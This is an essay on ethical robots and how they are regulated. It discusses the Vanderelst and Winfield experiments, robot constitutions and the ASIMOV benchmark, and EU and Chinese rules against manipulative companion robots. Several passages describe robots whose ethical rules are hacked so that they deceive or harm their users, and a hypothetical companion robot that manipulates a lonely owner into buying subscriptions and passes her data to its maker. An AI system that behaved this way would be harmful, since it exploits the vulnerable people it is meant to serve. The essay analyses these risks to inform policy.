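The shell-game robot shows why verification, validity, security or control alone is not enough. An engineer could verify that the aggressive version does exactly what its program specifies and still miss the fault, which is in the specification. Even the ethical version has a validity problem, because it has almost no incentive to let the player win. Security is also needed to keep a stranger from reversing the score, and control is needed so that the owner could stop the robot if that happened.

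Vanderelst and Winfield cite the call for robust and beneficial AI as one motive for building ethical robots. They summarise it as covering verification, validation and control, including machine ethics, but leave out security, which they later gave as their main reason for doubting such robots.

### Two conclusions from one experiment

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots. They wrote that such robots could be a "pragmatic solution" for protecting people in a robot's care, or for getting driverless cars to make ethical decisions. But they said ethical robots could not be the final answer, because an unscrupulous designer could easily turn one into something else. They thought developing ethical robots would increase the risk of malpractice unless there was governance backed by legislation.

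The 2018 version reports the same experiment but draws a different conclusion. Vanderelst and Winfield had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

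In the later paper, Vanderelst and Winfield consider the argument that if people can build ethical robots, it would be unethical not to. In response, they point to the risks from manufacturers, users and, above all, hackers who target the robot's few ethical rules.

They also changed what a robot should do if it can't confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. In 2016 they proposed that it stop working, but in 2018 they proposed that it carry on without the rules. That makes sense only if the robot is safe without them. A car might be, if it still has its brakes and ordinary collision avoidance. A care robot that lost the rule about respecting a patient's refusal would be more worrying, and anyone who could block its connection to the server could remove that rule.

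The best reply to the 2018 position is that capable robots now predict people's behavior with or without ethical rules. A driverless car has to estimate where a pedestrian will step in order to avoid her, and an attacker who controls the car can use the same estimate to hit her. Removing the ethical rules leaves that ability in place and takes away a possible restraint on it. Cave and colleagues similarly argue that machines without ethical reasoning are already open to error and tampering, so refusing to build ethical ones will not solve the problem, and that ethical reasoning might make some systems more resistant. They still take seriously the possibility that ethical reasoning is especially easy to corrupt.

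Alejandro Rosas goes further in the *Responses*. He expects robots will eventually learn all kinds of facts, including what hurts people and what helps them. He thinks it would be unwise to build such robots without also teaching them that harm is bad, because they would protect themselves even when doing so harmed others.

A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that intact ethical rules prevent an amount of harm *h* per robot each year, and that someone corrupts the rules with probability *p*. Let *e* be the extra harm that follows, beyond what the same attacker could have done with a robot that had no ethical rules. Then the rules are worth having if

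(1 − p)h > pe

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, leaving the rules out is safer only if *e* is more than 999 times *h*. Vanderelst and Winfield in effect claim that *e* is very large. Their critics can answer that it is close to zero, because the attacker already has the robot's predictions and motors. The shell game cannot settle this, because all three versions of the robot had the Ethical Layer. A better test would give the same attacker two capable robots, one with ethical rules and one without, and compare the damage.

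Given this reply, the risk of hacking alone does not justify leaving ethical rules out of every capable robot. Vanderelst and Winfield have a better case for cars, because *h* may be small there. Cars rarely have to choose whom to hit, and Winfield, Michael and colleagues thought in 2019 that the technology was far from able to reliably perceive and make such a choice. A car maker that added ethical rules would take on some risk for little benefit. A care robot could face conflicts over medicine, privacy and food every day, so its rules would have more chances to do good.

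A designer can also try to make *e* smaller. The "consequence engine" that preceded the Ethical Layer can only block actions, as an article on Robohub explains, whereas the Ethical Layer can also force them. Someone who corrupts a module that only blocks actions can do less with it, although blocking every action except a harmful one has much the same effect as choosing the harmful one. A module that can only stop the robot is even safer in a kitchen, but not on a motorway, where stopping can itself be dangerous.

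### The philosophers' objections and the replies

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to building any artificial moral agents, meaning machines that do their own moral reasoning. They examine the reasons researchers give for building them and find none good enough.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins first dispute the claim that robots with their own ethical rules are inevitable. They argue that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. Corti, for example, is an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. To prevent harm, van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer guards, sensors and limits on where people use the machines, which already work for lawnmowers and lifts. They would call the result a "safe robot"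 rather than a "moral" one, because the word "moral" may lead people to believe that the machine cares about them.

Fossa answers that Corti does not complete its task alone. If an automated service took the call, judged the risk and sent the ambulance, it would also take over whatever moral judgement the operator used to make. People could forbid such a service, but he doubts that they will decide whether to do so on moral grounds alone.

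Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that designers can manage an unpredictable machine by restricting where it operates. People don't mind when AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, makes surprising moves, because it can only play Go. Neely replies that a general-purpose robot cannot be confined to such a narrow setting. Neely seems right about a robot that cooks, talks and helps someone out of bed, though a company could often sell three simpler machines instead.

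Winfield agrees with the critics on other points. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, he doubts that moral reasoning would make the public trust robots. He thinks an old woman is more likely to trust a robot that can tell her why it did something and what it would do if she fell, and that then behaves as she expects. He also agrees that explicitly ethical robots are not inevitable.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude by calling for a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield called this premature in 2019 because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. The wording would be a bigger problem today, because a company could put a language model with a page of moral instructions into a toy and avoid the moratorium by making no claim about ethical reasoning.

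Cave and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to build ethical machines, but they want more research on the risks. One risk is that a corrupted robot could also be persuasive. People trust a decision more when they hear the reasons for it, which is part of the case for robots that can explain themselves. An unscrupulous maker could use the same ability to justify a harmful suggestion. The companion robot could tell its owner that it recommends the fall-alarm subscription because it respects her independence, and she couldn't easily check whether that was true.

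### When an honest designer's robot dithers

Ethical rules can also fail when nobody has tampered with them. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a robot that would put itself at risk to save another. They used small wheeled robots, some standing in for people, and a patch of floor representing a hole. The "people" could not see the hole and would drive into it unless something blocked their way.

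The rescuer's consequence engine simulated about 30 possible next actions every half second. If the choice made no difference to the person's safety, the rescuer kept itself safe. Otherwise it chose the action that was least dangerous for the person. When one person headed for the hole, the rescuer moved across and diverted them.

The researchers then sent two people towards the hole at the same time. *New Scientist* reported that in 14 of 33 trials, the robot spent so long switching between them that both fell in. In the other 19 it saved at least one, and in a few it saved both.

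The dithering probably happened because the engine made a fresh decision every half second. A small change in the robots' positions could make the other person look like the better one to save, and the engine's choice could change again by the time the rescuer had turned round. A designer could fix this by making the robot stick to its first choice for a few seconds.

The original rule doesn't specify which person the robot should help first when both are in equal danger, so the designer would have to decide. Choosing the nearest person is easy to program, but a random choice might be fairer.

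Still, a robot that looked after only itself would presumably have saved nobody, so the 19 partial or complete rescues are evidence that even a crude ethical rule can help. In *On internal models part 2*, Winfield (2014) said that the robot was not ethical in a sense that an ethicist might accept, but that even minimally ethical robots could be useful.

### Constitutions for robots

Much of the newer work uses written principles with trained models. A robot constitution is a list of such principles in ordinary language, which the model uses to decide whether to do something. Google DeepMind used one in 2024 in AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. Some of its rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, beginning with the one against injuring people. Others required the robots to avoid tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects.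 The robots also stopped if the force on their joints became too high, and a human supervisor kept them in sight, with a switch to turn them off.

In March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what they are for. A collision sensor can detect a cup in a robot's way, but not that the cup holds bleach and a toddler is reaching for it. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a model recognises such dangers. They built it from hospital reports of real injuries and from pictures of ordinary scenes, which they used to generate situations where something undesirable could happen.

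They also had models write constitutions from this material and then amend them, adding exceptions and detail where a rule was too broad. For instance, a rule against handling knives would need an exception for a kitchen robot. The model's answers matched human judgements most often, 84.3% of the time, when it used a generated constitution. It did worse with constitutions written by people and with no constitution.

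That leaves about 16 wrong answers in every 100. The benchmark concentrates on difficult or undesirable situations, while most of a robot's day is routine, so a household robot would not do something dangerous at that rate. But a robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day could hurt someone even with a much lower error rate. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, since the robot still has to detect the bleach in a cluttered room and stop its arm in time.

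ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of Google DeepMind's benchmark, addressed this problem more directly in September 2025. The accompanying paper, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describes images and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. A model has to recognise the risk and identify when someone should intervene. The researchers also trained models to reason about the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much weight it can lift. This test is more realistic, but it still measures a model's answers about a scene rather than a robot's actions.

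A constitution appeals to regulators because they can read it and ask for changes. But an unscrupulous designer can also change it, without knowing how to program. They might only have to delete a sentence, or add one saying that the owner's safety requires a subscription. Because of its training, the model might refuse a plainly cruel instruction, but it would be less likely to refuse one that sounded like good customer service.

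### Harms that no single robot's ethics can address

Some harms appear only when many robots behave in the same way. If a driverless car passing between a lorry and a cyclist moves a few centimetres away from the lorry, its passenger is slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. No single journey involves a decision to hurt anyone, but over millions of journeys this positioning shifts deaths from passengers to cyclists. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) call this the statistical trolley dilemma, after the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The pattern can't be detected from one car's trips, so somebody has to collect the accident figures for the whole fleet.

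Cave and colleagues note that people accept some errors from an individual driver, but a large manufacturer may repeat the same small error worldwide. They also worry that widely used machines could displace other people's values. A care robot that always puts a patient's own choice before her family's wishes might suit some households but offend others. If a few companies supply most of the robots, their defaults could become normal in places where nobody chose them.

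Other harms arise when people stop doing things because a robot does them instead. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that people who leave moral decisions to machines will get worse at making them. Poulsen doubts this, because people will still deal with one another. Neither side offers measurements. Similarly, even if a companion robot never manipulates its owner, her son may visit less often because he knows she has company. The robot could prevent that only by doing its job less well.

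A robot's ethical rules also cannot control what a company does with information after it leaves the robot. The companion robot could follow every rule about kindness and honesty while sending its maker a record of when its owner sleeps, falls and feels lonely. The maker could then sell that record to an insurer, which could raise the owner's premium.

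## Deciding what the rules should forbid

Ethical rules built into the companion robot can't stop its maker from selling records of how its owner spends her evenings, so some rules have to apply to the maker. Suppose a regulator wants to stop the company from using an old woman's loneliness to sell her fall alarms. It could hold the company responsible for whatever the robot does to her, or require the company to study the risks before selling the robot. It could also forbid the robot to manipulate her, or forbid the company to train it towards goals such as longer conversations. An honest company could follow any of these rules, but whether they restrain a dishonest one depends largely on what evidence proves a breach and how easily the company can comply only on paper.

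### A duty on the designer

In September 2010, people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science met at a retreat held by two British research councils. They wrote five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots, and published them online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted the rules with a commentary. The 14 authors, including Winfield, rejected Asimov's laws because those laws address robots as if they were people.

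Their second rule makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents, and requires them to design and operate robots to comply with existing law as far as is practicable. The other rules bar robots designed mainly as weapons, except for national security, and require makers to design for safety and security, as with other products. They also require that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, and forbid deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. In the commentary on deception, Boden and colleagues worry that once somebody is attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires that cost the owner money. The companion robot's sad face would be a good example.

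A duty of this kind is broad enough to cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet. To prove a breach, though, an investigator has to show who chose the sad face and what they knew about its effect on lonely customers. The woman has only a bill, so the evidence would have to come from emails, design reviews and sales targets, or from a former engineer willing to talk.

A company that wanted to comply only formally could make a small subsidiary with no money the responsible party. It could buy the conversation software and the sales prompts from different suppliers, so that each blamed the other, and state in the manual that the robot is a machine without feelings. Boden and colleagues accept that a designer and a user might share liability if the user's modifications contributed to a fault. That is fair, but it gives a dishonest company a reason to blame its customers.

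China's ethics guidelines for robot research, issued in November 2026, partly address this problem. They require companies that develop a robot jointly, outsource work or integrate other firms' parts to state who is responsible for what, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. But a contract can divide responsibility clearly and still assign most of it to a partner that can't pay.

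The British authors did not intend their rules as "hard-and-fast laws". In their commentary on the second rule, they assumed that nobody was likely to deliberately build a robot that breaks the law, but thought that designers, who are not lawyers, needed reminding of what the law requires. Six years after the retreat, Winfield and Vanderelst were writing about designers who would break the law on purpose.

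Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, sees a further difficulty with the second rule. If humans are responsible and robots are not, replacing a human with a robot removes a responsible agent. If a human carer pressed the old woman to buy things, her son could complain about that carer by name, but if a robot did so, he would have to work out which of several companies to complain about.

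### A required design process

Winfield later joined the British Standards Institution's working group on robot ethics, according to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. The group produced BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that incorporates the five rules. BSI published it in April 2016 and replaced it in March 2023 with an edition revised to help users better identify ethical risks.

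The guide extends ordinary safety analysis to ethical harms, which it defines as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards, including deception, loss of privacy and addiction.

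Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, applied the method to an imaginary robot teddy bear that recognises its owner, tells stories and crawls. They identified addiction as one hazard, because a child might play with the bear obsessively and neglect her family, and rated its likelihood as medium. They also noted that a child so attached to the bear would be more upset if it changed or broke, for instance if it stopped recognising her face. To reduce the risk, they suggested exploring a function that makes the bear say it needs to sleep, which would limit how long she played.

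The next step would be to check that the sleep function works. The 2016 edition's table of hazards has a column of suggested methods for this, including user trials, software verification and expert guidance, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017). A toymaker could measure how long children play with and without the sleep function, and ask parents what the children do afterwards.

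It would also have to check the function against the bear's other hazards. Winfield and Winkle want the bear to avoid language that suggests feelings, so that a child does not come to believe it cares about her. A bear that says it is sleepy might encourage much the same belief. A bear that simply stopped after an hour would avoid this, though the child might cry more.

The method can also lead designers to remove a feature. The imaginary bear let parents watch their child and speak to them through it. Winfield and Winkle recommended taking this out because they thought parents might come to rely on it too much. A company under pressure to sell bears might have been less willing to do so.

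A breach of a process rule is easy to prove, because an inspector can see that the file is missing, lacks a step or is dated after the launch. BS 8611, however, is guidance, so companies can neither breach it nor claim to comply with it. A law or a contract would have to make the assessment compulsory.

Even then, a dishonest company could fill in every column. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the assessment is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much. They recommend involving a wide range of users, along with psychologists or social scientists. The company could instead test its robot on happy pensioners with large families and rate the risk of dependence as low.

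The company could also choose a convenient comparison. One of the guide's general principles is that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human doing the same thing. A salesman who sat in a lonely woman's kitchen every evening would alarm most people, but the company could compare its robot to a single call from a call centre.

The file may still be useful to an investigator. If the company rated the risk of dependence as low in the file, but its sales reports describe lonely customers as the best market, the contradiction is good evidence that somebody knew about the risk. A company with no duty to write anything down would not have created that evidence.

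### A ban on certain behaviour

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some practices outright. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They carry the Act's highest fines, and two of them could cover a companion robot.

The ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect of these techniques must be to materially distort somebody's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

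The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of organisations that serve disabled people. The system need not use a manipulative technique, but its aim or effect must again be to distort behaviour materially, and the same condition of significant harm applies.

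According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time and the company need not have intended it. Under the same preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not manipulation in itself.

Suppose the companion robot offers its owner a $15-a-month fall alarm at the hour when she is loneliest, and looks sad when she hesitates. Her age may count as a vulnerability, and so may her isolation if a court treats it as a specific social situation. To show that the robot distorted her behaviour, an investigator could use the company's records to compare how often customers buy with and without the sad face.

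Harm is the most difficult condition to meet. The alarm costs her $180 a year, or $900 over five years. That might be significant for someone on a very small pension, but a court could easily decide that it was not, particularly if the alarm works. The case would be much stronger if the robot talked her out of calling a doctor or into handing over her savings. But the law may not cover a robot that sells slightly too much to many people, even though its maker would take $18 million a year from 100,000 such customers. The ban on manipulation does mention harm to groups, and a court might add the losses together.

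The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) advise companies and regulators on how to apply the bans. The law firm Freshfields points out that the guidelines are non-binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what the bans mean. The law can therefore adapt to new tricks, but a regulator may have to spend a long time assessing one robot.

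To comply on paper, the company could keep every sale small and have the robot mention safety each time it offers the alarm. It could describe the sad face as part of the robot's expressive design. It could ask the woman to confirm that she understands the price, so that her purchase would look informed.

China has considered making companies collect some of the evidence. Draft rules for human-like AI services, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, would require providers to assess users' emotional state and dependence on the service, and to step in when necessary, according to CNews' *Китай выпустил проект правил взаимодействия с антропоморфным ИИ* (2025). These assessments would be useful to an inspector, but requiring them would also give an unscrupulous company a legal reason to measure how lonely its customers are.

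### A ban on certain objectives

On 30 November 2026 China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Global Times reported that the guidelines bar developers from setting longer use or stronger emotional attachment as optimisation objectives. An optimisation objective is a quantity that developers try to increase when they train a robot or choose between versions of it. For example, a company would be optimising for longer use if it tested two goodnight messages and kept the one that made people talk for longer.

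The guidelines also require developers of companion robots to assess the risks of attachment and dependence, and how hard it might be for users to disengage. The robots must let users leave an interaction and end the relationship. Developers of robots for children, old people and disabled people must carry out a separate risk assessment, and must do a new one for any major update or new use.

Under a ban on objectives, an inspector does not have to prove that anybody was harmed. The company commits the breach while developing the robot, perhaps a year before a customer buys it. The evidence would be the formula that rewards the robot in training, the results used to choose between versions, or a bonus scheme that pays managers for hours of use. The company holds all of this evidence, so the ban is of little use unless somebody has the power to inspect it.

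The easiest way to comply with only the letter of the rule is to choose an objective that rises along with the forbidden one. Suppose the company trains its robot to maximise income from a $15 subscription. If 60% of customers renew after a plain goodnight and 70% after a sad one, the sad goodnight raises expected income per customer from $9.00 to $10.50. The robot learns to look sad, even though the word "attachment" appears nowhere in the company's files. A careless company could train its robot to do this without realising it.

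A regulator could ban companies from optimising robots for any measure that tends to rise with users' attachment, but the ban would cover most measures of commercial success. It could instead let companies optimise for income if they measured attachment separately and showed that it had not increased. Companies would then need a reliable measure of attachment, but they would have an incentive to choose one that showed no increase.

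The ban can also prohibit beneficial robots. A rehabilitation robot may need to persuade a stroke patient to practise for longer, and its developers could reasonably train it to do that, but the guidelines, read literally, would forbid this. An exception for treatment would help, although the maker of the companion robot would soon use it too, by arguing that company is good for the heart.

These guidelines also deter companies less than a law would, because they are not a mandatory product standard (N1, *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote*, 2026). The same ethics subcommittee wrote guidelines on brain–computer interfaces in 2024 for institutions and researchers to consult (刘, *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》发布*, 2024). The robot guidelines probably have similar force, though they do call for ethics reviews. A diligent review committee could ask to see what a robot is trained to maximise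 before approving a project.

### The shell-game robots under each rule

The shell-game robots are a useful test of these rules because anyone can read their objectives. The ethical robot maximises the player's score, the competitive one maximises its own, and the aggressive one minimises the player's. Suppose a company sells all three to people who bet money on the game. The table adds a broader ban on any objective whose score rises as the user does worse.

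| Rule | Ethical robot | Competitive robot | Aggressive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the designer | No breach | Breach if sold as an assistant, but not if sold as an opponent | Breach, if investigators can find out who is responsible |
| Required process | No breach if the file is complete | No breach if the file is complete | No breach if the file is complete and honest |
| EU ban on manipulation | No breach | Probably no breach, because it blocks the player without misleading her | Breach only if significant harm is likely |
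| Chinese ban on objectives | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Broader ban on objectives | No breach | No breach | Breach |

Only two of the five rules clearly forbid the aggressive robot, even though it deliberately misleads its user. The EU ban applies only if the stakes are high enough to cause significant harm, as when a player loses her savings rather than $5. The Chinese ban does not cover the robot because making a player lose is not a way to prolong her use or strengthen her attachment, and would probably lead her to stop playing.

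None of the bans stops the competitive robot, which doesn't lie to the player but is no help to her either. A regulator could require the robot's score to include the user's interests. Write the score of an action as

score = a × (player's q) + b × (robot's q)

The ethical robot has a = 1 and b = 0, the competitive robot has a = 0 and b = 1, and the aggressive robot has a = −1 and b = 0. Requiring a to be greater than zero would forbid the competitive and aggressive robots. But the competitive robot's maker could set a to 0.001, leave b at 1, and truthfully tell an inspector that the robot takes the player's interests into account.

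That would not change the robot's behaviour in the earlier worked example. When the player is heading for the wrong button, walking to the correct one scores 1.000 and pointing at it scores 0.994, so the robot still lets her lose. If a is 0.01, walking scores 1.001 and pointing scores 1.003, so the robot points. But it would still block a player who was already heading for the correct button, because the formula gives nearly the same score whether she wins or is stopped on the way.

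In this case, a rule with a minimum weight of 0.001 is worthless, while one with a minimum of 0.01 does some good. Few people outside the company could tell the difference by reading the rule. This gives a good deal of power to the people who draft it, who in China include some robot makers.

### China's plan for a mandatory standard

On 2 December 2026, two days after the research guidelines came out, China's industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The plan includes the off switch for emotional mode, the tamper-proof identifier and the ban on encouraging dependence, and would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship. A robot would have to indicate at all times while switched on that it is a robot, and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

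*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) also lists the plan's data requirements, which include informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data such as face scans, and time limits for deleting data. A scrapped robot's data would have to be destroyed irreversibly. If the standard also restricted what a company could do with data while the robot was in use, it might stop the companion robot's maker from selling data about the owner's habits to an insurer.

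This is still only a proposal to write a standard. The ministry invited comments until 9 December on whether to start the work, not on a legal text, and allowed 18 months for drafting (see N1). If drafting started immediately and took the full 18 months, it would finish around the middle of 2028. The ethics standard is one of nine in the package. According to ABC Color, the others cover topics such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and the robots' recording systems.

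Some of the proposed requirements, such as an off switch for the robot's emotional mode, would be easy to check. But a company could comply and still discourage people from using the switch, for instance by making the robot slow and unhelpful whenever that mode was off. The limit on "excessive" companionship would be much harder to enforce, because the drafters have yet to decide what counts as excessive. Three hours of conversation a day might be too much for a child with friends next door but reasonable for a widow who can't leave her flat.

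### Robot makers as drafters

The main drafters of the ethics standard include Peking University, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and three robot makers, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, according to N1. The three companies made about 62% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to Counterpoint figures that Inc. Russia cites. Unitree's founder and AgiBot's co-founder are also deputy directors of the ministry's committee on humanoid robot standards.

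Involving them helps because they know things a civil servant would be unlikely to know. 陈 (2026) reported in *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉* that, at the committee's annual meeting in February 2026, the founder of another robot company described a batch in which several robots walked badly. His engineers eventually traced the fault to the way a worker had applied glue to the motors. AgiBot's co-founder told 陈 that nearly 80% of the factory tasks that people do well and ordinary automation does badly depend heavily on touch, for which the industry has no standard sensor design. Drafters without such knowledge could easily write a requirement that no factory can meet, or one that a company can satisfy with a trick any engineer would recognise.

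The ethics standard needs people who understand loneliness and how children and old people become attached to machines, as well as people who know about glue and sensors. N1 and ABC Color name no organisation for patients, parents or older people among the drafters. Peking University may supply some of the missing expertise, but it would still be odd to let companies that could profit from "excessive" companionship largely decide what the term means.

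The risk is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. A company can do this through modest proposals, such as a test that its own robots already pass, or a vague word where a number would cause it trouble. UBTECH has a particular interest in the standard because it will affect how humanlike robots may behave, and one of the company's brands launched a humanoid robot with styled hair in June 2026. Capture can also make rules too strict. Large manufacturers might welcome expensive tests that a start-up with a safer robot could not afford.

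The ministry has not published a draft yet, so nobody can say whether the companies are weakening this one. But in 2024, five organisations in Shanghai, including an AI industry association and a humanoid robot innovation centre, wrote guidelines for humanoids that show what an industry text can look like. OODA Loop's *China’s Laws of Robotics* (2024) reports that the guidelines say makers should guarantee that their robots "effectively safeguard human dignity". They also call for more practical measures, such as emergency response systems and training for users. If a robot failed to safeguard human dignity, its maker would probably not admit it, and an inspector would probably struggle to prove it.

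Excluding the makers would probably produce a worse standard. It would be better for them to explain what a robot can measure and what a change would cost, and for people with no financial interest in the robots to decide how much dependence is too much. The ministry could also publish the changes each company proposes, along with the company's reasons. If UBTECH asked for a higher limit on daily conversation, a doctor or a rival company could then challenge the request before it became part of the standard.

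## Testing and certifying a robot before sale

A ban on manipulation or "excessive" companionship can keep a robot off the market only if somebody checks the robot before it goes on sale. Under EU law, this check is a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For most robots with moving parts, those requirements are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027.

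Under the Regulation, a machine has a drive system and linked parts, at least one of which moves. A companion robot with wheels and arms fits that description, but the Kumma bear, which cannot move, does not. The Regulation excludes cars, weapons and machines designed for military or police use. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover them. It does not define a household appliance, so the companion robot's maker could argue that its product is one, like a robot vacuum cleaner. If that argument fails, the company has to comply.

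### From risk assessment to CE mark

The maker begins with a risk assessment, which describes the robot's intended use and predictable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. For a robot that carries tea, the hazards might include an arm hitting the owner's face and hot tea spilling in her lap. The maker must design out each hazard if it can. Otherwise it must add protection, such as a sensor that stops the arm, and warn users about any remaining risk.

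If the maker intends the robot's behaviour to change after sale, the assessment must cover the hazards the maker can foresee from these changes. The European Union also requires that such a robot never act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at all times.

These requirements concern safety in the ordinary sense. The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and an overpriced fall-alarm subscription is not one. Its ergonomics rules come closer to covering the companion robot's sad face. They require makers to minimise psychological stress on the operator, and they require some self-evolving machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through facial expressions. An inspector could perhaps argue that a sad face timed to sell a subscription is not an appropriate response. But the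 rules, which also cover tiring postures and the pace of work, are meant to reduce discomfort and stress, so a robot that kept its owner calm while selling her things would probably pass.

The maker then puts the risk assessment into a technical file, along with drawings, test results, instructions and a list of the standards it followed, and keeps the file for at least ten years. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they give reasons and need it to check compliance. The program that decides when to offer a subscription is not safety-related, so the maker could probably withhold its code.

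After the conformity assessment, the maker signs a declaration that the robot meets the requirements and puts the CE mark on it. Signing the declaration makes the maker legally responsible for that claim. Often, nobody outside the company has examined the robot, though a buyer may take the mark as a sign that some authority has approved it.

### Which robots need an outside examiner

Annex I of the Regulation lists the categories of machinery that may need outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for this work.

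| Where the machine falls | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | The maker alone |
| Annex I, Part B | The maker alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body |

Looking human, talking or living with a vulnerable person does not put a robot on the list. Part B includes devices that lift people, but only if somebody could fall more than 3 metres, so a care robot that lifts a patient out of bed would not qualify on that ground.

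The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories in Part A. Four are hardware, such as vehicle lifts. The other two, points 5 and 6, cover systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 5 applies to safety components that a company sells separately, and point 6 to machines with such a system built in.

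For machines under point 6, outside assessment is compulsory only for the safety system. Suppose the companion robot keeps learning to recognise its owner's feet so that it doesn't roll over them. A notified body must examine that function, but it need not examine the conversation software in the same robot. If the robot learns only which songs its owner likes, no outside assessment is required.

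The Regulation also leaves "self-evolving" undefined. Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common systems that learn in the factory and then stay fixed. The law firm Gowling WLG takes the broad view in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), telling manufacturers that any machine learning in a safety function will require a notified body.

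The narrow reading of "self-evolving" fits the wording better, since the term would add very little if it covered everything that uses machine learning. The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a fixed model can also fail to recognise a person in an unusual position. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a company can try to avoid outside examiners by fixing the model before sale, doing all further learning on its own computers, and describing the result as an ordinary software update.

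Where a notified body is compulsory, the maker chooses among three procedures. In EU type-examination, the body studies the technical file and tests a specimen that represents the planned production. Its certificate lasts up to five years, and the maker alone is responsible for making its robots match the specimen. In full quality assurance, the body approves and audits the maker's whole system for designing, making and testing its products. In unit verification, the body tests the individual machine.

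European Union rules make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient examiner. The company must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a type-examination certificate must tell the others. But the company still chooses and pays the body, so a strict body could lose business to a more lenient one.

### Moving machinery within the AI Act

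Some of these robots were also going to face requirements under the AI Act. Annex I of that Act, which is separate from the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but apply to products covered by Section B laws only after the requirements are written into those laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

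Few robots may be affected at first, because the UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the two conditions for AI in machinery to be high-risk. Northern Ireland applies the Machinery Regulation under its post-Brexit arrangements, and the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes a UK government memorandum on the change, which gives both conditions. The AI must protect people or property, or be able to endanger them if it fails. The machine must also belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides outside assessment. Those categories include Part B machines, even if their makers avoid a notified body by following the standards.

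If a fixed model does not count as "self-evolving", a companion robot that uses one would probably be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the requirements for high-risk AI.

The Commission now has to supply the missing requirements through delegated acts, detailed rules that it writes and the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

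Manufacturers wanted the change to avoid having to prove the same thing twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. The Department for the Economy reports that the main complaint at the British government's meetings with businesses in Belfast was also the complexity of following several laws at once.

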